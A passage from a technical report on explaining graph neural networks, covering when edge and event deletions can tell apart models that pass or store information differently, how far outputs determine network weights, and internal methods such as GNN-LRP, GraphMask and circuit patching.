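One such test may not be enough. Suppose that in a third model both nodes keep a memory. Without the edge at the second step, this model returns 5, just like the receiver model. To tell them apart, the tester also has to run the models with the edge removed only at the first step. The third model then returns 5, while the receiver model returns 1.

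Removing an edge for one step can also stop a node from retaining its value. An appendix to Vu and Thai's 2022 version traces how node 3 updates its memory in their construction. Node 3 sends its value, 5, to node 2 in the first layer, node 2 sends it back in the second, and node 3 stores what comes back. If edge 2–3 is missing at the first step, the 5 never returns, so node 3 loses it and the source model returns 1, as the receiver model does. Removing edge 1–2 at the first step instead leaves this exchange intact, and the receiver model then returns 1 while the source model returns 5.

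Whether a tester can run these experiments depends on what the model accepts as input. *GRExplainer* defines snapshot data as a sequence of graphs, each with its own edges. If a model reads such data, removing an edge from one snapshot is an ordinary edge perturbation, and the third theorem doesn't apply. A traffic model usually reads one road network for the whole sequence, so the tester would have to run the model one step at a time, supply a different graph at each step and carry the memory over. That takes more control than submitting a sequence and reading the forecast, but the tester doesn't need to inspect the memory or the weights.

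Knowing the architecture can also settle the question. Vu and Thai say that their proofs apply to T-GCN, but T-GCN, as described at the start, uses a road's old state only to update that same road. Node 3 could store the 5 but could not send it to node 2 at a later step. A tester who knows that a model works this way can rule out the source model without running any tests.

### Layers in a network without a memory

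Vu and Thai say that their third proof does not apply to static graph neural networks. Without a memory, both models in the proof pass node 3's current value through node 2 to node 1, so their transparent models are identical.

Whether the limit applies depends on how much detail the explanation gives. Each variable in a transparent model pools a node's messages from all layers, so it doesn't record which layer a message was sent in. If the explanation must include the layer, the limit applies again. A small worked example, which is not one of Vu and Thai's results, shows this.

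Take two networks with three layers each. A layer can either leave all values as they are or replace each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, which amounts to multiplying by the adjacency matrix $A$. The late network leaves the values alone in its first layer and multiplies by $A$ in the other two. The early network multiplies by $A$ in its first two layers and leaves the values alone in the third. Both compute $A^2X$. On the path, with the value 4 at node 3 and zeros at nodes 1 and 2, the values at nodes 1, 2 and 3 are:

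| | Late network | Early network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 4, 0) |
| After layer 2 | (0, 4, 0) | (4, 0, 4) |
| After layer 3 | (4, 0, 4) | (4, 0, 4) |

After the first layer, the 4 is still at node 3 in the late network but has moved to node 2 in the early one. No change to the input can reveal this difference, because the two networks compute the same function of $A$ and $X$. Deleting edges replaces $A$ with the same sparser matrix in both networks. GNNExplainer's fractional edge weights also change $A$ identically in both, so its gradients are the same too. Adding copies of nodes, as xPath does to isolate a path, would not help either, because the networks give the same output on every graph.

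To separate them, one has to block an edge in a single layer. With edge 2–3 missing from one layer only, node 1 returns:

| Layer without edge 2–3 | Late network | Early network |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 4 |

Blocking an edge in the first layer has no effect on the late network, which uses no edges there, but the early network depends on edge 2–3 in that layer.

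The example doesn't rely on unusual parts. Many graph networks give one weight to a node's own value and another to the sum of its neighbours' values, so that layer $l$ computes

$$h^{(l)} = a_l\, h^{(l-1)} + b_l\, A\, h^{(l-1)}$$

If $a_l$ and $b_l$ are single numbers, reordering the layers does not change the output, just as reordering factors does not change their product. Three different layers therefore give six networks that compute the same function. The same holds with a ReLU after each layer, as long as all features and weights are non-negative. With negative values, the order can affect the output, so a tester could use such values to distinguish some of the six networks.

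For many purposes the layer is irrelevant. Both networks use the same input and send it along the same edges in the same order, so an explanation that highlights 3→2→1 is right about both. The layer matters when modifying the network. If an engineer removes the third layer to save computing time, the early network still works because its answer is complete after two layers, but the late network returns 0 at node 1.

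In both the memory example and the layer example, the network uses one input edge several times, so deleting the edge from the input removes every use at once. If the data contains a separate graph for every time step, a tester can delete the edge from just one of those graphs. But the input doesn't contain a separate graph for every layer, so blocking an edge in one layer requires access to the network's internals.

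### How the trained pairs came about

Vu and Thai assembled pairs of networks from separately trained layers. The networks in each pair have identical outputs but keep their memory in different places. In the synthetic task, six nodes form a ring, and two networks that read two time steps must predict the largest signal seen at the opposite node. One network carries information from the first step to the second in the source node, while the other uses the whole ring.

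The task is to predict traffic speeds in Shenzhen and Los Angeles from past data. Each city's two networks differ in how many roads take part in the memory and in the range and meaning of the stored values.

The difference in the number of roads is more informative than the difference in the range of values. The latter could be superficial, because a network that multiplies every value by ten before storing it and divides by ten when it reads the memory still works the same way.

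The pairs show that the problem doesn't depend on hand-set weights or a three-node graph, because trained layers can support either kind of memory. Two complete networks trained in the ordinary way from different starting weights would almost never agree exactly on every input, so the researchers probably had to assemble a pair to get exact agreement. The pairs therefore don't show how often an ordinary traffic model has a twin, or where such models tend to store their memory.

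A more direct experiment would train many complete networks from different starting weights, remove edges at single time steps, and record where each network stores its memory. Vu and Thai report no such experiment.

There is, however, a general argument that twins exist if the networks can be large enough. For any temporal network that reads a limited number of steps on one fixed graph, we can build a second network in which each node stores only its own past features, and which repeats the first network's entire computation from the beginning at every step. The two networks give the same outputs for all features and for all edge deletions that last the whole sequence, but each prediction of the second uses only messages sent during the current step. So however the original network works, changing features and deleting edges for the whole sequence cannot establish that information crossed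 an edge at an earlier step.

To imitate a two-layer network over ten steps, the second network needs 20 layers and room for ten sets of features at each node, so a tester who knows that the network under study has two layers can rule out the second. Vu and Thai's assembled pairs make it plausible that a typical trained network has a twin of its own size and architecture, but this is still an open question.

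### Explainers that delete single events

In event-based data, every edge has a date. If one account pays another on Monday and again on Tuesday, an explainer can delete Tuesday's payment and keep Monday's. On the path, with one event between nodes 2 and 3 at each step, this is the test that distinguishes the receiver model from the source model. Event deletion therefore meets the condition as Vu and Thai state it.

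Several recent explainers work this way. *Greedy and CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024) introduces two that look for a small set of past events whose removal flips a prediction about whether a new link will appear. GreeDy repeatedly removes the sampled event that shifts the prediction most, until it can make no further progress. CoDy uses a tree search, so it can go back and try other combinations. Both need only the model's inputs and predictions, and the published version, *CoDy* (2025), also describes the method as model-agnostic. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Network via Quantum-Inspired Evolutionary Algorithm* (Mitani and Sasaki, 2026) presents an explainer that also keeps or removes individual events and queries the model. It gives each event a probability of being kept, samples up to 500 combinations and adjusts the probabilities based on the results. It can search either for events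 that preserve a prediction or for events whose removal changes it.

An event's date isn't enough to tell when a model used it, because the model can use one event more than once. Liu and colleagues describe two stages in TGN, a widely used event-based network. When an event happens, the memory stage updates the memories of the nodes involved. When a prediction is due, the embedding stage looks up each node's recent events and combines them with the current memories. The same payment can enter through both stages, and deleting it from the history removes it from both.

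Suppose a network must return the largest payment an account has received, and the only payment so far is 5. One model writes the amount into the account's memory when the payment happens and later reads only the memory. Another doesn't use the memory and instead looks up past payments when it makes the prediction. Both models return 5, or 0 if the payment is removed from the history, or 6 if the amount is changed to 6. With more payments, their outputs still match whichever payments the explainer deletes, provided the lookup covers them all. GreeDy and CoDy could show that the payment mattered, but not whether the model combined it with other information when the payment happened or when it made the prediction.

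Some explainers do treat the two stages differently, though not for this purpose. Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier methods T-GNNExplainer and TempME for holding the final memory fixed. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, and both groups instead trace contributions back through the network's internals. The criticism is fair if the user wants to know which events mattered. With the memory fixed, deleting the payment has no effect on the model that relies on its memory, so the explainer would wrongly report the payment as irrelevant.

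Combined with a full rerun, however, the same test would be useful:

| What the tester does | Model that uses its memory | Model that looks up payments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Deletes the payment and rebuilds the memory | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the payment but keeps the old memory | 5 | 0 |

The test in the last row distinguishes the two models, but it requires holding the memory fixed while changing the events. Someone who can only submit a history and read the prediction cannot do this.

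Deleting an event can also cause the model to use another event that it previously left out. Qu and colleagues tested their explainers on a TGN that keeps only the latest message when a node has several in the same batch of events. If an explainer deletes the latest event, an earlier one from the batch can take its place in the memory. Similarly, if the embedding stage reads a fixed number of recent events, the next older event replaces the deleted one. The change in the output then reflects both the deletion and the replacement.

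The searches also favour recent events, although a memory is most useful for old ones. GreeDy and CoDy consider at most 64 candidate events near the prediction. Mitani and Sasaki consider the ten closest events for each node and at most 220 in total. An older event that survives only in a node's memory may never be a candidate.

This may be one reason the searches often fail. On a dataset of Wikipedia edits, the versions of CoDy found a set of events that flipped the prediction in at most 54% of cases where the model had been wrong, and at most 18% of cases where it had been right. T-GNNExplainer did so in 22% and 5%. Another reason, Qu and colleagues suggest, is that most past events may support a correct prediction, so removing a few of them has little effect.

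Mitani and Sasaki tested six search methods on both TGN and TGAT, an event-based network without a memory, which allows a rough comparison. When the aim was to change the prediction, the methods scored higher on TGAT in 11 of 12 comparisons. On Reddit data, their own method scored 0.825 on TGAT and 0.597 on TGN. One would expect this if some of the influence in TGN sits in memories that the deletions don't reach. But the two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the memory.

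*GRExplainer* selects edges within each snapshot, which is finer than deleting an edge from the whole sequence, but it then merges the selected parts into one explanation. Unless the merged graph keeps the dates, a reader can't tell when an edge mattered. A model's memory also may not belong to any particular node. EvolveGCN, the snapshot model in *GRExplainer*'s experiments, carries information forward by updating the weights of its message-passing layers, which all nodes share.

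*Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* scores parts of a temporal graph by their structural influence and a decay over time. This decay is only appropriate if older inputs matter less to the model. That would be wrong for both the receiver and the source model, in which a 5 from long ago counts as much as one from the latest step.

*From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) goes beyond deleting facts from knowledge graphs whose facts have dates. It uses a record of how the trained predictor ran to choose which facts to edit and what values to replace them with, then reruns the predictor on the edited facts. The rerun confirms that an edit changes the prediction but, as with the payment, does not by itself show at which stage the predictor used the fact.

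## How far a model's outputs determine its weights

Vu and Thai's theorems concern testers who may make only certain changes to an input. Mathematicians have studied how far a network's outputs determine its weights when a tester knows the architecture and can query every possible input. They have mostly studied feedforward networks, which take no graph as input and pass numbers through one layer of units after another. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU. In many such networks, the outputs determine almost everything about the weights and biases. This doesn't contradict Vu and Thai, because the theorems rest on different assumptions.

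### Changes that no query can detect

Take a ReLU unit with a single input $x$, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. When $x$ is 5, the unit computes 10 and contributes 30 to the output. A unit with the weights 4 and 1.5 computes 20 and also contributes 30. When $x$ is negative, both contribute 0, so for every input

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) = 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x)$$

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. So does swapping two units in the same layer, as long as each keeps its own weights. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2024), in *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, explain that units can be swapped because of the network's wiring and rescaled because of the activation function. For example, tanh satisfies $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$, so a tanh unit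 allows a change of sign but no other rescaling. An incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 could become −2 and −3, but not 4 and 1.5.

Rescaling preserves most of what an explanation would need. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. In the example, the product is 6 for both units. These products, similar products for the biases, and the signs of the weights determine the whole network up to rescaling if every hidden unit has at least one non-zero incoming and one non-zero outgoing weight.

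A GNN with ReLU units has the same symmetries inside each node's state. For a state with two entries, these include swapping the entries at every node, or doubling one entry and halving the weights applied to it. Neither change moves information to a different node.

### What the outputs determine

Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) proved in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* that two tanh networks that compute the same function on all inputs differ only by these symmetries (permutations and sign changes). The function also determines the architecture, so the tester doesn't need to know it beforehand. The theorem requires every hidden unit to have a path to the output. Duplicate units must also be merged first, because if two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

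The points where a ReLU network's output changes slope give information about its weights. A ReLU unit is off while its input is negative and on while it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the inputs, so the input space divides into regions with one linear formula each. The slope changes at the boundary between two regions, where a unit switches. For example, the slope of the unit $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4)$ jumps from 0 to 6 at $x = 2$. The position of the jump gives the ratio of the bias to the incoming weight, and its size gives the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves only the unit's scale unknown.

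With several inputs, the boundaries also show which layer a unit belongs to. Consider a network with two units in its first layer and one in its second:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big)$$

The first-layer units switch along the lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$. The second-layer unit switches along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive. When $x_1$ is negative, the second-layer unit's first input is 0, so the unit switches along $x_2 = 1$ instead. Its boundary therefore bends where it meets the line $x_1 = 0$. A tester who maps the slopes can infer that the bent boundary belongs to the later layer.

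In 2020, Rolnick and Kording used this geometry to reconstruct networks from their outputs. Stock and Gribonval cite an attack that recovers a remote network's weights to floating-point precision by sending it carefully designed queries.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two units in its input layer and each hidden layer has an open set of weights that can be recovered from the network's outputs over the whole input space, up to permutation and rescaling of the hidden units. Because the set is open, sufficiently small changes to these weights preserve this property. Grillo and Montúfar constructed these networks so that, in some part of the input space, every unit's boundary leaves a crease in the output and the boundaries of any two units in neighbouring layers cross. They also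 excluded accidental cancellations.

Cancellations matter because a crease shows where a unit switches, but not on which side the unit is on. Stock and Gribonval give an example with one hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) - 1$$

Both networks have creases at 0 and 1, and the slope rises by 1 at each. But when $x$ is 0.5, both hidden units are off in the left-hand network and on in the right-hand one. In the left-hand network, the products of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are −1 and 1. These sum to zero, so reversing both units changes the output only by a constant.

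For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval found that the outputs on some bounded set of inputs determine the weights, up to permutation and rescaling, if and only if two conditions hold. No unit's incoming weights and bias may be a multiple of another's, and no group of units may have products that cancel as they do here.

### Hidden symmetries

Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers most architectures, not most weights. In deeper ReLU networks, a crease can also disappear because a later layer is off. The following network has one unit in each of two hidden layers, and $t$ can be any number below 1:

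$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) - (1 - t)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

The first unit switches on when $x$ reaches $t$, but the second stays off until $x$ reaches 1, so the output doesn't depend on $t$. When $x$ is 0.75, the first unit's value is 0.75 if $t$ is 0, 0.25 if $t$ is 0.5, and 0 if $t$ is 0.9. No query can reveal which value $t$ has. Researchers call this kind of freedom in the weights a hidden symmetry, because neither permutation nor rescaling accounts for it.

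Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out when a first-layer boundary can move without changing the network's function. They studied networks with two hidden layers and at least two units in the input and first hidden layers. If some second-layer unit is on at any point along a first-layer boundary, every network with the same architecture and function has that boundary. A boundary can therefore move only if the whole second layer is off along its entire length. The theorem assumes generic weights, which excludes a negligible set with accidental alignments. They also built networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking the layers two at a time can't establish identifiability.

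Grillo and Montúfar constructed open sets of weights with hidden symmetries, where the function does not fully determine the weights even though no unit can be removed. Weights drawn at random from a normal distribution have a positive probability of landing in such a set, and also a positive probability of being identifiable. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, report experiments by other researchers in which networks were more likely to be free of hidden symmetries when their layers were wider, and less likely when they had more layers.

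A tester who doesn't know the architecture faces further ambiguity. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, compare two small networks, one with two hidden layers and one with a single hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Two ReLU networks with different numbers of layers can both return 0 for negative $x$, $x$ itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for larger $x$. Their outputs therefore don't reveal the number of layers, as those of tanh networks would. Zhang and Bölcskei translated ReLU networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. They proved that two networks agree on a box of inputs exactly when a fixed list of rules can turn one network's formula into the other's. The theorem holds for any real weights if the networks meet a mild non-degeneracy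 condition. It describes all the networks that produce the same outputs on the box, but the outputs don't determine which of these networks produced them.

Some hidden symmetries would not mislead a user. In the example with $t$, $x$ passes through the same two units in the same order in every version, so an explanation that reports only this route is correct for all of them.

### Fewer queries

An explainer collects far fewer outputs than these theorems assume. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that knowing a function on just part of its domain can only increase the number of networks that fit. For example, on inputs between 0 and 1, both of Zhang and Bölcskei's networks return $x$, and so does a network with a single ReLU unit.

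Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give conditions under which the outputs on a subset of inputs determine the weights of a deep, fully connected network up to permutation and positive rescaling. Stock and Gribonval proved a weaker result for networks with one hidden layer. If every hidden unit has non-zero incoming and outgoing weights, and no unit's incoming weights and bias are a multiple of another's, then the outputs on some finite set of inputs rule out all nearby weights except rescalings. For a network with 10 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, at most 11 × 51 = 561 inputs are needed. But a network with very different weights might still give the same outputs on those inputs, and which inputs work depends on the weights that the tester is trying to find.

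The number of outputs needed can't be much smaller. Grillo and Montúfar proved that the functions an architecture can compute vary in as many independent directions as it has weights and biases, minus one for each hidden unit, because each unit can be rescaled without changing the function. The same network has 601 weights and biases and 50 hidden units, which leaves 551 independent quantities if it has a single output. An explainer that collects 200 outputs can't determine them all. A single query barely constrains the weights. For a network with one hidden layer whose activations are never zero, Zhao and colleagues describe in their survey how to transform the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and adjust the second layer to keep the output for one chosen input the same.

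Where the queries fall matters as much as their number. Perturbations close to one input may cross few boundaries or none, and within a single region they reveal only a linear formula. If a tester evaluates $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-4)$ only for $x$ between 3 and 5, every output equals $6x - 12$, which a network without a ReLU could also compute.

### Message-passing networks

There appears to be no comparable theorem for message-passing networks in general. On a fixed graph, one can rewrite a GNN as a large feedforward network with a separate unit for every entry of every node's state. This network repeats the same weights at every node, and the weights between the units of two non-adjacent nodes are zero. Such networks are a vanishingly small part of all feedforward networks, so Grillo and Montúfar's open set of identifiable weights may not contain any of them.

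The restrictions could also make identification easier, since they exclude rival networks. Stock and Gribonval show this with a network that returns its input:

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - x) + t$$

Any $t$ works if the architecture has an output bias. Otherwise, $t$ must be 0. Graph layers add other ambiguities, such as the order of layers in the two networks that both computed $A^2X$.

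Control engineers study a related problem. In *Local Identifiability of Networks with Nonlinear Node Dynamics* (2024), the tester knows the graph and the nonlinear function at its nodes, sends signals into some nodes, measures others and tries to recover the weight of every edge. The measurements must come late enough for the signals to cross every edge on the way. The problem is different for a GNN because its edges usually share weights and the graph is an input that the tester can change.

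One positive result concerns a single graph layer that its designers built to be interpretable. Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, give each node $i$ a positive score $q_i$. A node with a high score keeps its own features, while the surrounding graph determines the value of a node with a low score. The layer multiplies the features by the matrix

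$$R = \big(p(L) + Q\big)^{-1} Q$$

where $Q$ has the scores on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $L$ is a matrix computed from the graph's edges (the normalised Laplacian), and $p$ is a learned polynomial whose values lie between 0 and 1 on the interval from 0 to 2. Tremblay and colleagues proved that if two choices of $p(L)$ and $Q$ give the same $R$, one is the other multiplied by a constant. Inverting the matrix helps to show why:

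$$R^{-1} = I + Q^{-1}p(L)$$

If $p$ is known, one can read each score off the diagonal, because the diagonal entries of $p(L)$ are all positive. If $p$ is unknown, the ratios between the scores are still fixed, and the explanation relies on these ratios.

This theorem starts from $R$, which is inside the network, so a user who sees only predictions doesn't have it. After this layer, the model applies a nonlinear function, pools the nodes and passes the result through another small network, so different matrices could still lead to the same prediction. The scores come from a separate GNN of any depth, whose weights the theorem doesn't cover.

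### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The phrase "up to permutation" resolves much of the apparent conflict. In Vu and Thai's square, node 1's prediction depends on nodes 2 and 4 as an ordinary network's output depends on two hidden units, and models A and B differ by a swap of these two nodes. Swapping hidden units in a feedforward network is harmless because it doesn't matter which unit does which job, but in a traffic model nodes 2 and 4 are different roads, so the swap changes which road carried the information. Vu and Thai's first theorem is about this difference, which is not covered by the feedforward theorems.

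For the same reason, an explainer that changes only features can fail to determine a model's weights even when they are generic. If the relays discard their own values, it can measure only the sum of the fractions of node 3's value that they pass on, so it can't tell whether the first relay passes on 0.7 and the second 0.4, or the reverse.

The second theorem depends on the small number of queries. Deleting edges on the path 3–2–1 gives only four outputs for node 1, and many different networks can produce the same four. The third theorem allows many more queries, but none that change the graph partway through a sequence.

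Exact twins may well be rare among trained networks of a given architecture when the tester can make any query. But an ordinary explainer makes only a few hundred queries around one graph, and the results may fit a great many models that differ elsewhere. Even a tester who recovered every weight would still need to work out what the weights do together, and several higher-level descriptions may fit them equally well.

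## What access to the internals adds, and where it is ambiguous too

Someone with access to the internals can tell apart the two models in each of Vu and Thai's three pairs by running them and reading the messages. In the square, node 2 sends the 5 to node 1 in model A, and node 4 sends it in model B. On the path, node 3 sends its value in one model and nothing in the other. In the pair with a memory, the 5 is stored at node 1 in one model and at node 3 in the other.

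A trained network is harder to read because its messages are long lists of mostly nonzero numbers, and many of the messages make no difference to the prediction. Some methods pick out the messages that do affect it, but even with full access to the internals, not all of these methods separate the three pairs.

### Tracing the output back along walks

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) present GNN-LRP in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. The method starts from the model's output and divides it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share of the output (its relevance) to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. GNN-LRP computes a separate relevance score for every walk through the graph.

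The three-node network from the start of this report returned 11 at node 1. In the last layer, 3 of this came from node 1's own state and 8 from node 2's. The 3 was itself the sum of 1 and 2, and the 8 was the sum of 2, 1 and 5. The walks therefore score as follows:

| Walk | 1→1→1 | 2→1→1 | 2→2→1 | 1→2→1 | 3→2→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The formula $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ does not show whether node 2's value arrived by two walks or by one walk that doubled it. The table shows two walks, each carrying 2.

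For a GCN with several units per node, the rule is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}\; R_{kL\ldots}$$

where $J$, $K$ and $L$ are nodes in successive layers, $j$ and $k$ are units within $J$ and $K$, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the edge and $h_j$ is the unit's value. The modified weight $w^{\wedge}$ equals $w + \gamma\max(0, w)$. With $\gamma = 0$ the division is strictly proportional. A larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions, which makes the scores less noisy in deep networks.

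Because a walk lists one node per layer, it also records when a message moved. The early and late networks from the section on changing both features and edges send the value 4 from node 3 to node 1 along the same edges but in different layers. In the late network, GNN-LRP assigns the whole 4 to the walk 3→3→2→1, where the value stays at node 3 for one layer. In the early network, it assigns the 4 to 3→2→1→1, where the value stays at node 1 for one layer. GNN-LRP also distinguishes the two models on the square, because it credits 3→2→1 in one and 3→4→1 in the other.

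GNN-LRP gives a less clear result for the pair on the path. Node 1 returns the larger of 5 and 3, and a ReLU network can compute the maximum of $a$ and $b$ as $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ or as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. With $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, the first version gives node 3 no relevance. The second also gives it none if $\gamma$ is 0, but about 2.1 out of 5 if $\gamma$ is 1. In the one-source model node 3 always gets zero, so GNN-LRP separates the pair only if the other model computes the maximum the second way, and then only for some values of $\gamma$. That separation reflects the arithmetic inside node 1 rather than anything node 3 did, although a method for studying internals should respond to internal differences.

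To test GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues added or removed nodes in an order based on its scores and measured how the output changed. No other method did better in 13 of 14 comparisons, and GNNExplainer did better in the remaining one. But the early and late networks would give identical results on this test because it only changes the input and measures the output, so it can't confirm that GNN-LRP assigns a walk's steps to the right layers.

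The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. If the user only wants the total for a subgraph, *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* shows how to compute it in one backward pass by adding up the shares at each layer before moving to the next. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds individual walks by keeping only the best continuation from each node. The search is exact for walks through single units but approximate for walks through whole nodes, because a node's score sums over many units.

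One test of the method used a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people and a four-layer network that predicts who gets infected. The five highest-scoring walks included the true chain of infection with a recall of 94.22%. Finding the best walk took 0.137 seconds, while scoring every walk would have taken an estimated 3,000 years or more. The true chain comes from the simulation, so high recall is evidence about the network only if the network learned to follow such chains. This is plausible because the network's accuracy was 82.5%, close to the best possible 83.1%.

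### Following events through a memory

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to event-based temporal networks. They pass relevance back from the prediction through the embedding stage, which combines recent events with the nodes' memories, and then through every earlier memory update. An event's score is the total relevance of all walks through the messages it produced when it updated the memories, plus any relevance that reaches it directly in the embedding stage.

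Keeping those two parts separate distinguishes the two payment models, which both returned the largest payment an account had received. All the relevance flows through the memory update in the model that writes the payment into memory, but arrives in the embedding stage in the model that looks up past payments. The same method would distinguish Vu and Thai's memory pair, because the relevance leads back to a stored value at node 1 in one model and at node 3 in the other.

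In a simulated epidemic among 500 people, the researchers measured how well the top-ranked events covered a full chain of infection, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Relevance through memory and embedding | 0.844 |
| Deleting one event at a time and rerunning the model | 0.352 |
| Relevance in the embedding stage only | 0.104 |
| T-GNNExplainer, which holds the memory fixed | 0.055 |

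The low score for the embedding stage alone suggests that this network keeps most of its information about the chain in memory.

A second task was to detect groups of attackers in a social network, where one group is enough for a "yes". If a graph contains two groups, deleting single events tends to miss both because the other group still produces a "yes", as with the two motifs earlier. Tracing relevance identified both groups in the example Xiong and colleagues show. On real data, with 468,558 political events, their method took about 20 minutes, while deleting the events one by one would have taken an estimated 325 days. Its results on that data were mixed, and a much simpler score, the gradient multiplied by the input, did slightly better when the researchers added the top-ranked events to an empty history.

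### Replacing messages in one layer

Relevance scores divide up a single run. They don't tell the user what the network would do without a particular message. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, test this with a method called GraphMask. Every message $m$ in every layer gets a gate $z$, which is 1 to keep the message and 0 to replace it:

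$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1 - z)\,b$$

The replacement $b$ is a fixed vector that GraphMask learns for each layer. Deleting messages instead can disrupt a network trained only on nodes with many neighbours, even when the messages' content is irrelevant. GraphMask trains the gates to keep as few messages as possible while the output stays within a set tolerance of the original.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues show that searching for the best gates separately for each prediction is misleading. They trained a network on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges to decide whether one colour, say black, had more edges than another, say blue. The network has to count both colours, but a single black edge is enough to reproduce a "yes", and a graph with no edges is enough to reproduce a "no". A search that is given the answer finds these tiny graphs, which don't show what the network counted. The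 researchers call this hindsight bias.

GraphMask avoids it by training one small network on many graphs at once to set all the gates. This network takes as input the message and the states of its sender and receiver, but not the final prediction. In the table, precision is the share of kept edges that had one of the two colours, and recall is the share of edges in those colours that the method kept.

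| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for each graph | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, one rule for all graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The researchers then applied GraphMask to a three-layer network that answers questions by combining several documents. They could replace 73% of the messages while lowering accuracy by 0.4%. More than half of the remaining messages were in the first layer, and edges between mentions with no other connection mattered only in that layer. When the researchers fitted the gates to each example instead of using a shared rule, only 0.4% of the remaining messages were in the first layer and 91% were in the last. Removing the first layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer's, which supports the shared rule's results.

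An explainer that deletes edges from the input can't produce findings like these, because each deletion affects all three layers. GraphMask can distinguish the early network from the late one, and the two models on the square from each other, because it has to keep different messages for each. With a gate for each time step, it could also distinguish the memory pair, although Schlichtkrull and colleagues did not apply it to temporal networks. It may not distinguish the pair on the path. Replacing node 3's value of 3 with a zero leaves the output at 5, so GraphMask can discard that message in the two-source model, and the explanation then matches the one for the model in which node 3 sends nothing. That explanation is correct about what the prediction needed, but it omits the comparison that the network made.

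### Searching for circuits

GraphMask identifies messages between nodes of the graph. Other researchers look for circuits, small sets of a network's own units and connections that are responsible for some behaviour. Their basic tool is activation patching. They run the network on an input, overwrite one internal value with the value it has on a different, "corrupted" input, and record how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every connection, so attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead:

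$$(z'_i - z_i)^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the values of the sending unit on the original and corrupted inputs, $\mathcal L$ measures the difference in output, and $\psi_j$ is the receiving unit. Scoring every connection takes two forward runs and one backward pass.

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to graph networks. A GNN uses the same units at every node, so each connection gets one score per node, and MINAR averages them. The corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges as the original but different features. MINAR then builds the circuit from complete paths between input and output through the highest-scoring connections.

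The first test was a two-layer network that computes shortest distances from a source. The textbook method for this, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeatedly updates each node's distance by

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N_v}\,(d_u + w_{uv})$$

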